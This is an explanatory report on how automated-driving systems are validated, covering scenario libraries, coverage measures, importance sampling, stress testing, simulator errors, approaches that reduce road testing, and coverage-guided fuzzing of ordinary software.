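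Expert analysis, recorded traffic and crash reports each miss different scenarios. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2020) points out that experts cannot work through all the combinations in an open environment, and that recordings help only if they contain traces of the relevant phenomena. Using recordings also requires an argument that the recording sites resemble the places where the car will drive. Crash reports show what went wrong for human drivers, but an automated car may fail in situations that people handle without thinking.

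### One cut-in at three levels

In a cut-in, a vehicle from the next lane moves in just ahead of the automated car. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines the terms PEGASUS engineers would use to describe a cut-in at three levels of detail.

| Level | What it contains | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A description in words | On a motorway, a slower car moves into the automated car's lane |
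| Logical scenario | Parameters with ranges, and often their probabilities | Gap up to 90 m; speed difference from closing at 20 m/s to pulling away at 10 m/s |
| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | Gap of 9 m; automated car at 30 m/s, other car at 22 m/s |

The ranges in the middle row come from *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024), which reduces a cut-in to those two numbers. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) lists more parameters, including the distance at which the other car starts to change lanes and how far it travels during the change. Parameters can also depend on each other. For example, tight curves tend to have particular lane widths, so a logical scenario may need rules that exclude impossible combinations.

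Only the concrete scenario can be run, and it becomes a test case once someone adds a pass criterion. Suppose the automated car takes half a second to react and can then brake at 8 m/s², which is near the limit on a dry road. It is closing on the other car at 8 m/s, so it loses 4 metres of the gap before it brakes and another 4 metres while it slows to that car's speed. It therefore needs a gap of 8 metres, and it passes this test with a metre to spare.

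The PEGASUS process links these levels to the data. In the project flow chart that Thomas Form presented, engineers convert recordings to a common format, match them to logical scenarios and store those scenarios with their parameter ranges. They then add pass criteria, choose concrete cases, run them in simulation, on proving grounds and on real roads, and use the results in a safety argument.

### Choosing among ten billion cases

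A realistic cut-in needs more than two parameters. These could include the speeds of both cars, the gap, the duration of the lane change, the other car's braking, its size, the curve of the road, the lane width, the grip of the surface and the light. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion cases. At one second per simulation, a single computer would need about 317 years. A thousand computers would need about four months to test one version of the software on this one type of scenario.

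A grid search runs every combination of chosen values but leaves all other values untested. If testers try gaps of 9, 18, 27 and so on up to 90 metres, with the speeds and braking above, the car passes every test, although it would crash at any gap below 8 metres. Neurohr and colleagues warn that any such grid can miss safety violations, and that a very fine one produces many redundant tests. Testers can reduce the problem by adding the extreme values of each range, if the danger lies there.

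Covering every combination of only a few parameters at a time takes fewer tests. Ten parameters with ten values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values. Each test covers one combination from every pair, so somewhat more than 100 well-chosen tests can cover them all. This works well if failures depend on one or two parameters. But if a failure needs particular values of three parameters, 150 tests can cover at most 15% of the 1,000 combinations of those three. Menzel and colleagues note that such methods generate test cases systematically but offer no way to determine a meaningful level of coverage.

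Testers can also draw scenarios at random with the frequencies seen in traffic. This is operational testing in a simulator, so it depends on the simulator and the frequencies being accurate, and most of the scenarios drawn are harmless. Neurohr and colleagues observe that choosing test values by frequency assumes that a scenario's frequency reflects its importance for safety, although unlikely combinations of values may be the critical ones. Importance sampling is one way to test such combinations more often.

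### From test results to a crash rate

To turn the results of deliberately chosen cases into a crash rate, testers have to weight each one by its exposure, which is how often the car will meet that case. The calculation for cut-ins is

crashes per hour = (cut-ins per hour) × Σ p(x) f(x),

where p(x) is the share of cut-ins with parameter values x, and f(x) is the probability that the car crashes in such a cut-in. The sum is the failure-rate formula from earlier, applied to one scenario type. Some invented figures show how much the weights matter:

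| Type of cut-in | Share of cut-ins | Crash probability | Crashes per million cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 98.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Tight | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Very tight | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1 |

If the car meets four cut-ins an hour, it will crash during one about once every 227,000 hours. A tester who ran equal numbers of all three types and simply counted the crashes would overestimate the crash rate per cut-in by a factor of about 3,000.

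Adding up the crash rates for all scenario types in the operational design domain gives a total crash rate. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) also multiplies each rate by the severity of the crash, so that the total measures risk to people.

Most of the estimated crash rate in the example comes from the rarest cut-ins, whose frequency is the hardest to measure. If these cut-ins were three times as common as assumed, the crash rate would almost triple. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses 414,770 recorded cut-ins to estimate how often each combination of gap and speed difference occurs. A collection of that size would contain about 41 of the very tight cut-ins in the table, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 30%, while a collection of 3,000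 would probably contain none.

In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) propose choosing the range of each scenario parameter so that the car meets values outside it less often than a set threshold. If other vehicles cut in four times an hour and the threshold is once in 10,000 hours, the range may exclude only one cut-in in 40,000. Few datasets are large enough to show where that limit lies, so the researchers estimate it by smoothing the observed values or by fitting a curve to the most extreme ones.

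Recorded scenario frequencies also describe traffic around human drivers. If automated cars leave larger gaps, other drivers may cut in more often, and the recorded frequencies will then be wrong for automated cars even if the recordings were perfect.

### Does one case represent its class?

A scenario library saves effort only if testers can run a few cut-ins and draw conclusions about the others. Whether that works depends on where the failures are. For example, suppose two of 100 inputs fail and a tester can run only two tests. The tester can pick two inputs at random from all 100, or divide the inputs into two classes and pick one from each, which is called partition testing.

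| How the tester chooses two inputs | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| Both at random from all 100 | about 4% |
| One from a class with only the two failing inputs, one from the other 98 | 100% |
| One from each of two classes of 50 | about 4% |
| One from a class with a single working input, one from the other 99 | about 2% |

If the overall failure rate is r, k random tests find a failure with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k. One test in each of k classes finds a failure with probability 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_k), where rᵢ is the failure rate in class i. If all the classes are equally large, partition testing is never worse than the same number of random tests, but in the example with two classes of 50, it raises the probability from 3.96% to 4% at most. Partition testing does much better than random testing only when some class consists mostly of failures. It can do worse when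 testers run many of their tests in small classes where the system works.

In *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984), Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing in simulations and found it nearly as good at finding failures for the same number of tests. Since random tests often take less work to produce, they argued that random testing could be the better choice. In a later comparison, Hamlet and Taylor found a clear advantage for partition testing when failures were concentrated in a few input classes.

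In automated driving, a class called "cut-ins" is too broad to be of much use, while "cut-ins with less than a second to react" might be worth many tests. Engineers can often predict such classes because braking follows simple physics. A car that avoids a crash with a gap of 9 metres should also avoid one at 12 metres, all else being equal. Neurohr and colleagues call this property smoothness, meaning that a slight change in the parameters causes only a slight change in the result.

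Perception is less predictable. The car may use a neural network to recognise other vehicles, and Neurohr and colleagues note that small changes in the input can make such programs misclassify objects. Passing a test with a silver van at noon is therefore weak evidence that the car will recognise a white van against a bright sky. Smoothness is a fair assumption for the braking software once it has the correct positions and speeds, but assuming it for the complete car requires separate evidence.

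### Measuring completeness

Testers also want to know whether the library has enough classes. The simplest method is to tag each recording, by hand or automatically, with terms such as "lane change", "braking" or "slower vehicle ahead", and then check which combinations have appeared.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from a list of 95 conflict types that originated in a study of human driving. People label some ten-second clips, and a large AI model that processes images and text learns from them to label many more. A small model that needs little compute then learns to predict those labels from data the car's perception software has already produced. This makes it practical to label very large collections, but the small model can reproduce any bias in the larger model's labels. It may also miss cases in which the car's perception failed, because it relies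 on that perception.

Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each moment of traffic as a graph, with road users as nodes and relations such as "follows" or "drives in the next lane" as links. They defined 18 common patterns and searched for them in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from a simulator. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes overall.

The comparison exposed large gaps in the simulated traffic. In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and often reveals a slower vehicle in front of it. Mühlenstädt and Bause found cut-outs at intersections in 8.2% of the real scenes and only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Combinations of patterns differed even more, with following and overtaking appearing together in 15.2% of real scenes but 1.8% of simulated ones. A library can therefore contain every pattern and still have few examples of how they combine.

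Clustering avoids defining patterns by hand. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues trained a neural network to sort three-second motorway scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then asked how many scenes one must record before any missing category would probably have appeared.

Roßberg and colleagues modelled recording driving scenarios as drawing balls from an urn, where each colour is a scenario category and one extra colour is the unseen category. If the unseen category makes up one scenario in 100,000, the rule of three gives about 300,000 independent recordings for a 95% chance that it appears. They also required every known category to appear. Their simulations, which they describe as approximate, gave between 296,000 and 302,000 recordings, depending on the number of categories.

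They conclude that a dataset of 300,000 recordings contains, with 95% confidence, every category that makes up more than one scenario in 100,000. But the calculation includes only one unseen category. If there are 1,000 rare categories, each making up one scenario in 100,000, then each has a 5% chance of being absent from the recordings. About 50 will be missing, and together they make up one scenario in 2,000.

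A scenario with a frequency of one in 100,000 can also occur often in a large fleet. If each car meets one scenario a minute, a fleet that drives four million miles a week at an average of 25 miles per hour will meet such a scenario almost 100 times a week.

An unfamiliar scene can go unnoticed even if it appears in the data. The network that Roßberg and colleagues used assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, so it can misclassify a new kind of scene as a familiar one.

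### The dimension nobody listed

All these measures compute coverage from a fixed set of labels or recorded quantities, so two scenes count as the same if those values match, however much the scenes differ otherwise. Suppose the description of the cut-in omits road grip. The car passes the test with a gap of 9 metres on a dry road, but on a wet road with half the grip it would need 12 metres and would crash. A library could reach 100% coverage of the listed parameters with dry-road tests alone, and more recordings would not help unless they included grip.

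Clothing is a less obvious example. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), engineers at a car company reported that the colour of a pedestrian's clothes could make the perception software miss part or all of the person, for instance when the clothes blended into the background. Someone who described pedestrians only by position, speed and direction would have no reason to vary the colour.

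Testers can sometimes find a missing dimension by comparing simplified scenarios with the recordings behind them. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) did this with drone footage of German motorway traffic. The footage contained no crashes or near-crashes, so they started the cars closer together to make the situations harder. They produced 3,620 simulations from 362 suitable cut-ins and ran each one with both the recorded and the simplified movements of the other vehicle, using four driver models in place of an automated car.

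One simplified cut-in scenario used parameters similar to those in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, and assumed that the car cutting in held a constant speed. Adding that car's acceleration brought the results closer to the recordings. Treating the lane change as instantaneous produced many false failures, because it gave the driver model less time to react.

The errors were more dangerous when De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated a vehicle braking ahead. With parameters similar to the regulation's, many simplified scenarios passed although the recorded versions failed. The best choice of parameters also depended on the driver model and on what counted as a failure, so parameters that work for one car may not work for another. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend requiring manufacturers to justify their choice. However, comparing simplified scenarios with recordings can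 reveal only what the recordings contain, and a drone's record of positions and speeds does not include road grip or the colour of someone's coat.

The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as when a camera system working as designed misclassifies a white lorry as sky. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown ones through analysis, varied simulations, long road tests and monitoring of cars in service. When they find one, they can add it to the library and reduce its risk in the same way.

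The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not proof that no unknown hazardous scenario remains. Producing that evidence again requires the statistical methods and large mileages that scenario testing was supposed to reduce. A related standard, ISO 34502, helps developers search more systematically by considering separately what could disturb a car's perception, its response to traffic and its vehicle control. This makes omissions less likely, but people still have to think of the disturbances.

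Neurohr and colleagues add that a library that was complete when engineers compiled it may be incomplete by the time the car is on sale, because new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and people alter their behaviour around automated cars. The researchers consider continuous monitoring and updates unavoidable.

### A closed freeway

In November 2026, several driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

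Roadworks and police cars are familiar parts of traffic, and PEGASUS had a layer for temporary changes to the road. The reports do not identify the scenarios Waymo had tested, so we cannot conclude from them that its library lacked a freeway closure. The company may have tested closures that looked different, or tested this kind and misjudged the results.

The events show why such a case is hard to describe with the usual parameters. Patrol cars holding back traffic have the same positions and speeds as any slow vehicles ahead. Passing slow vehicles is normally correct, but here it was wrong because of who was driving them and why. The graphs that Mühlenstädt and Bause built record whether a road user is a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle, but have no separate type for police, so they would represent the patrol cars in the same way as two slow vans.

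A test that checks only for collisions would also have passed these cars, since they hit nothing. Waymo's low crash rates don't capture such events either. To detect the failure in simulation, engineers would have needed a library scenario with a closure and a rule that counts entering the closure as a failure.

### How companies decide that they have tested enough

Engineers still have to decide when to stop testing. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine experts at nine companies in six countries about how they decide. Nearly all of them combined simulation with tests of real hardware and vehicles, and they used a mixture of requirements, coverage figures, mileage and certification tests to decide when to move on. One company released its system in stages with mileage targets. Two experts relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear,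 and two said that time and resources limited how much they could test.

None of the nine experts reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. They could add recorded and generated scenarios indefinitely, but some of the generated ones were unrealistic. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the experts through existing contacts. Still, if the industry had an accepted rule, at least one of the nine would probably have mentioned it.

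The car company in *From Research to Practice* had the same difficulty. Its practitioners proposed 12 open questions about testing, half of them about completeness. Others then rated the questions for importance and urgency. Two tied for the highest score, 4.4 out of 5, and both were about end-to-end systems, in which one neural network handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. The practitioners wanted to know how this design changes testing and how to argue that the testing is complete.

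Song and colleagues searched 1,389 papers and selected 17. Sixteen present ways to generate critical scenarios, and only one addresses completeness. Its method groups recorded traffic by driving skills such as changing lanes, models how the parameters vary together and generates plausible variations. The 21 practitioners who discussed the papers found this relevant, but it remained unclear how to set a coverage target, how much coverage is achievable, how to measure it meaningfully, and how any such measure relates to safety. The search covered only end-to-end systems, so the count understates the wider literature on completeness. Still, the count suggests that researchers have put far more effort into finding new failures in these systems than into deciding when they have tested enough.

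The practitioners also found many of the methods hard to use. Much of the company's library was recorded drives that its tools could not freely search or modify, and even simple scenarios had too many parameters to explore thoroughly. The practitioners liked methods that concentrate on situations a car can only just handle, because differences between software versions are clearest there.

European projects are trying to make libraries larger by linking them. Companies and research groups have built separate databases, often from one region and in their own formats. The SUNRISE project developed a layer that lets a user search several databases at once by entering a description of an ODD. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how representative and complete the results are, and records that let someone reconstruct a search later. Op den Camp and de Gelder, who work on these projects,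 hope that users will eventually be able to treat the databases as one European collection.

Searching several databases together should help with regional gaps. A developer with recordings only from German motorways could find scenarios from Swedish winter roads without sending a car there. But a shared search is limited to what the databases recorded, so if none of them recorded who was directing traffic, combining them will not add that information. Exposure figures are also harder to combine than scenarios. A database of ordinary driving shows how many cut-ins occur per hour, whereas a crash database contains only the cut-ins that ended in a crash. If users merge the two without recording each case's source, dangerous cut-ins will appear far more common than they are.

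## Speeding up the search for rare crashes in simulation

A simulator can run continuously on thousands of computers, and nobody gets hurt when a simulated car crashes. But realistic simulated traffic is mostly as uneventful as real traffic. A tester who only runs the traffic and counts the crashes, a method called plain or Monte Carlo simulation, uses nearly all the computing time on drives in which nothing happens.

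Suppose an automated car crashes in one simulated drive out of ten million, a probability of 10^-7. As with road deaths, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of crashes. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the estimate requires about 100 crashes, or about a billion drives. At one second per drive, a single computer would take 32 years, and the margin of error at 95% confidence would still be about 20%.

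### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids most of this work by drawing dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. The failure-rate formula needs only one new term, q(x), the probability with which the tester draws situation x. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the crash probability r unchanged:

r = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over situations drawn from q, in which each crash has a weight of p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. If the tester draws a situation 1,000 times too often, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The average is correct as long as q(x) is above zero for every situation in which the car could crash.

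Suppose all the risk in the example comes from very tight cut-ins, which occur in one drive out of 100,000 and end in a crash one time in a hundred. If the tester puts such a cut-in into every simulated drive, the crash probability per run rises to 10^-2, and 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 10^-5, so the estimate is 100 × 10^-5 / 10,000, or 10^-7. The runs take under three hours. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) was an early application of the method to this kind of manoeuvre.

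### A precise wrong answer

The tester in this example had to know that the car crashes only in tight cut-ins. Suppose an oncoming car also drifts into its lane once in a million drives, and half of these encounters end in a crash. The true crash probability is then 6 × 10^-7. But the simulation contains only cut-ins, so the estimate is still 10^-7, with the same reported error of 10%. The tester cannot tell from the results that the estimate is six times too low, and more runs would reduce the reported error without correcting the estimate.

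Giving the oncoming car a small chance of appearing satisfies the mathematical condition but hardly helps. If it appears once in ten million runs, a test of 10,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of never including it. If it does appear and causes a crash, that crash has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to 0.1%, more than 1,000 times too high. Statisticians call such a method unbiased because the average over all possible tests is correct, but nearly every test gives a figure that is too low.

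Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that sampling around known failures can underestimate the risk without any warning in the data. In their example, a quantity X follows a standard bell curve, and the system fails if X is very high or very low. The tester knows only about the high failures and centres the sampling there. If the system fails above 4 or below −3, low failures are over 40 times as likely as high ones, but samples centred on 4 fall below −3 only about once in 800 billion draws. The estimate therefore misses almost all the risk, while the error calculated from the samples can look acceptable.

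Their remedy is to train a classifier on a first batch of simulations and use it to draw a boundary that contains every failure but may also contain some safe runs. Sampling within this boundary gives an upper limit on the failure probability. The guarantee holds only if making conditions more extreme never turns a crash into a safe run. Like the smoothness assumption in scenario testing, this condition is more plausible for braking than for perception.

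### Adaptive stress testing

Developers often want an example of a crash to study more than they want a crash rate. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. The researchers found several types of near-collision and reported them to the developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars.

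The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's movement or a sensor error. The simulator then advances, the car responds, and the program receives a reward that is higher for more likely disturbances. If a run ends without a crash, the program receives a penalty, which can depend on how close the vehicles came to each other. Over many runs, the program learns to cause crashes with the most likely disturbances it can find.

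The search does not measure the crash rate, because the likeliest path to a crash might have a probability of 10^-12 while millions of other paths add up to 10^-7. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the search tends to return crashes that no driver could have avoided and to repeat the same type of failure. They got more varied failures by adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

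In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried the method on the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the position that the truck perceives. Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, but after training, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

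That percentage measures how well the program learned to cause collisions, not the risk of one. The only bound on the risk here comes from the 2,000 collision-free runs, which by the rule of three imply a collision probability below 0.15% for this cut-in and these sensor errors.

Most of the collisions followed a similar pattern and needed very unlikely errors, so Warner and colleagues also tried a generative model, which they repeatedly retrained on the 30% of error sequences that had brought the vehicles closest together. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors behind them were much more likely and more varied. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough. The other five were failures of the planning software, and these are more useful to a developer than hundreds of similar, unlikely crashes.

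### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling is harder in heavier traffic. A single cut-in may have only a few parameters, but a drive among dozens of vehicles, each choosing a move ten times a second, has thousands. No tester can work out by hand which combinations to draw more often. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to do this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023).

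In the simulator, the surrounding cars normally drive like people in recorded traffic. When one of them could endanger the car under test, the network sets the probability that it makes a dangerous move. The simulator divides the move's probability in ordinary traffic by the probability the network set, and multiplies these ratios over the whole drive to get the weight. Training penalises the network for crashes with large weights, because they make the estimate unstable.

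Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task because almost all the training data showed harmless driving. The "dense" version deletes the harmless moments and joins the rest. In that experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

The main simulation used 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, with a crash probability of 1.58 × 10^-7 per drive. Measuring that probability to within 30% took 190 million plain drives but only about 91,000 with the trained network, a reduction by a factor of 2,100. For 25-kilometre trips, the factor was about 940. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million.

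These are large savings, though the method is still some way from ideal. About 290 of the 91,000 drives would have ended in a crash. About 30 equally weighted crashes would have given the same precision, so the weights must have varied a lot. The check against plain simulation is also rough, because its 234 million drives would have included only about 37 crashes, enough to reveal a large bias but not one of 10% or 20%.

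Feng and colleagues ran into false precision in one variant of their method, where the network collected training data using the same strategy it was learning. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low. Collecting the data with a fixed strategy solved the problem. They could see the error because they had results from plain simulation of the same car. Someone testing a much safer car would have no such results to compare with.

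### Work since 2025

Several of the same researchers have since proposed an independent driving test for automated cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Autoware, an open-source driving program, on a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test track. About 3,500 laps gave an estimate of 3.01 × 10^-3 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. Plain simulation could have measured such a high rate to within 30% in about 10,000 miles, so this result is weak evidence that the method would work for a car as safe as Waymo's.

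The laps were more useful for finding faults that nobody had listed. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck after steering around a car that had edged in. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, which a scenario library could easily have missed. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explains how the simulator chooses which vehicle to make dangerous. The simulator estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test, so situations that are dangerous for human drivers come up far more often than in plain simulation. A failure in a situation that a human would handle easily comes up only about as often as before, so a few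 thousand laps will miss it unless it is common.

Other researchers choose among recorded drives instead of inventing new ones. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 118 test cases from 55,920 ordinary 15-second recordings and 90 crashes. They wanted to include unusual cases, and weighted the selection to resemble the whole collection. This keeps the tests close to real driving and makes them cheap enough to recreate on a track. But 118 passes alone would only show that the failure rate is below about 2.5% per case, so any much lower estimate of the crash rate has to rely on the weights and human crash statistics. The researchers also left out single-vehicle crashes.

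### When the simulator is wrong

Importance sampling corrects for the tester's choice of situations, but not for errors in p(x) or f(x). In the first example, suppose drivers cut in tightly three times as often as the traffic model assumes, and the real car is twice as likely as the simulated one to crash when they do. The true crash probability is then six times the estimate. Running a million simulations instead of 10,000 would reduce the statistical error from 10% to 1%, but the estimate would still be too low by a factor of six.

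Small errors can also build up over a drive, because the simulator calculates the probability of a sequence of moves by multiplying the probabilities of the individual moves. If it underestimates the probability of each of 20 moves by 10%, it underestimates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of about eight.

Liu and colleagues checked their traffic model against five years of crash records from Michigan. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. The match is partly built in, because the researchers adjusted how often simulated drivers make different errors, such as overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, to bring the crashes into line with real statistics. A model adjusted in this way can have the right number of crashes but the wrong mix of causes. If it has too many inattentive drivers and too few drunk ones, its crash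 rate may be right for human traffic but wrong for an automated car that copes better with one group than the other.

Records of real crashes can help make simulated dangerous driving more realistic. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) trained a scenario generator on such records. In 1,000 simulations each, collision rates were 1.7% to 4.5% with a baseline and 7.9% to 20% with the generator. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also uses real crash records, to counter unrealistic behaviour, movement and frequencies in existing simulations. However, crash records of this kind cover only the mistakes of human drivers.

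Sensors are another weak point. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other vehicles, in simulation and on the track, so their crash rate leaves out every crash that begins with a failure to detect something. Warner and colleagues included sensor errors, but chose their size from an assumed specification instead of measuring them. They argue that sensors meeting the specification should do at least as well as the simulated ones. That argument covers errors in the position of the nearest vehicle, but a real camera can also miss a vehicle altogether.

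### World models

Some developers now use world models, neural networks that generate the scene around the car and continue it in response to what the car does. These models can produce camera images as well as traffic, so they could help with the sensor problem. But they can also generate impossible events, such as a vehicle appearing from nowhere, and a crash with such a vehicle is not evidence of a fault in the car.

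*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping separate counts of what the tester requested, what the network generated, and what remains after removing duplicates and impossible events. For example, a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with only cars. In the main experiment, 304 of 360 requests led to complete results and 56 to partial ones. In a smaller check on other routes, 74 of 80 were complete, though a complete result is not necessarily realistic.

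They suggest that testers stop once new runs add little coverage and few new failures, and the estimated failure rate has settled. This is a sensible way to manage a budget, but a network that never generates a certain kind of crash would pass this check too. World models also make it harder to calculate a crash rate, because importance sampling needs the probability of each situation in real traffic, and a generated video doesn't provide it.

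The obvious way to validate a simulator is to compare its predictions with real driving. Testers can do this for frequent events such as hard braking, and large fleets can now do it for minor crashes. For deaths, the comparison would require hundreds of millions of miles of real driving, which simulation was meant to avoid.

### Ten ways to reduce road testing

Simulation is only one way to reduce the distance that cars must drive on real roads. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) compares ten approaches, using automatic emergency braking as its main example. Such a system can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no reason.

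| Approach | How it saves testing | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Count hazardous actions instead of harm | False braking is more common than the collisions it causes | The share of false braking that causes harm is known |
| Split a failure into steps | Testers measure the trigger and the response to it separately | Figures taken from older systems still apply |
| Use redundancy | Each independent part can meet a looser target | The parts do not fail together |
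| Accept less certainty | 67% confidence needs about a quarter of the distance that 99% does | Someone can justify the added risk |
| Test sequentially | Testers can check results as they arrive, without restarting after each failure | The limits in the test are at least as strict as the safety target |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Earlier knowledge counts as evidence | The prior is justified |
| Choose demanding routes | Hazards come up more often per mile | Testers can correct for the choice of route |
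| Extrapolate from near misses | Near misses are more common than crashes | Both follow the same statistical pattern |
| Replay old recordings | New software can run on existing sensor data | The new sensors would have recorded the same thing |
| Test scenarios | Testers skip uneventful driving | The scenarios cover the relevant situations and their frequencies are known |

The first approach can greatly reduce the test distance at fairly little risk. If one in 50 false brakings causes a collision, the acceptable rate of false braking is 50 times the acceptable rate of collisions. Testers can then look for false braking directly and need only a fiftieth of the distance. But they have to know what fraction of false brakings cause collisions, and for a fully automated car that fraction may depend on how the car drives.

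The main advantage of sequential testing is that testers don't have to start again after a failure. It saves less testing than one might expect. To pass a system sooner than an ordinary failure-free run would, while keeping the chance of approving a bad system at 1%, testers would have to accept a more than 90% chance of rejecting a good one.

Choosing demanding routes is importance sampling on real roads. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had calculated how much driving it saves, partly because a route has so many features that could affect a car's behaviour. Extrapolating from near misses is better supported. Earlier studies used it to estimate collision rates from much less driving, and the estimates were consistent with traffic statistics, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a crash.

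The survey's ratings are the researchers' own judgement, but it is hard to dispute their main conclusion that none of the ten approaches has generally accepted rules for its use or can fully replace driving on real roads.

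## Fuzzing and estimates of what remains unseen

Ordinary software can be tested much faster than a car, because a computer can run a small program thousands of times a second. Fuzzing takes advantage of this speed. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, runs another program on them and checks for crashes or other faults.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that Google had been fuzzing its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. This fuzzing had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, puts the open-source part of this effort at about 10 trillion inputs a day. Even at that rate, a fuzzer only samples the input space, so someone still has to judge what a long run without a crash shows.

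### One turn of the loop

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they record which parts of the program each input runs. Suppose the program under test opens image files. The tester supplies a few ordinary images to start from, and the fuzzer then repeats a short loop:

1. It picks one of its stored files, often favouring small files and ones that run quickly.
2. It changes the file at random, for instance by flipping a few bits or deleting a block.
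3. It runs the program on the changed file.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file and reports it.
5. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the store. Otherwise it throws the file away.

Storing files that reach new code makes a large difference. Suppose a faulty piece of code runs only if a file contains four particular bytes in a certain place, and the program checks them one after another. Purely random bytes would all be right about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the bytes one at a time, because each correct byte leads to new code and the fuzzer stores the file. If each attempt takes the latest stored file and sets a randomly chosen one of the four bytes to a random value, the fuzzer needs about 1,024 attempts on average to find the next correct byte, and about 4,100 to find all four.

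If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, this feedback doesn't help until all four are right. Starting from valid files avoids some of these obstacles, since a slightly damaged image still has most of the structure the program checks for.

### What the oracle misses

A crash is a convenient oracle, but many faults don't cause one. A program that reads one byte past the end of a block of memory often gets whatever is stored next and carries on. Testers therefore build the program with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop it when it does something forbidden. AddressSanitizer, for example, detects many reads and writes outside the memory the program has reserved. Such faults can expose data even when nothing crashes. Böhme mentions a bug in a web-page parser at Cloudflare that leaked private keys and passwords in 2017.

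A memory check doesn't detect wrong colours in an image, but testers can look for them by running two programs that should do the same job and comparing the results. If two decoders turn one file into different pictures, either one of them is wrong or the file format is ambiguous, and a person has to find out which. The comparison misses any mistake that both programs make, and separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

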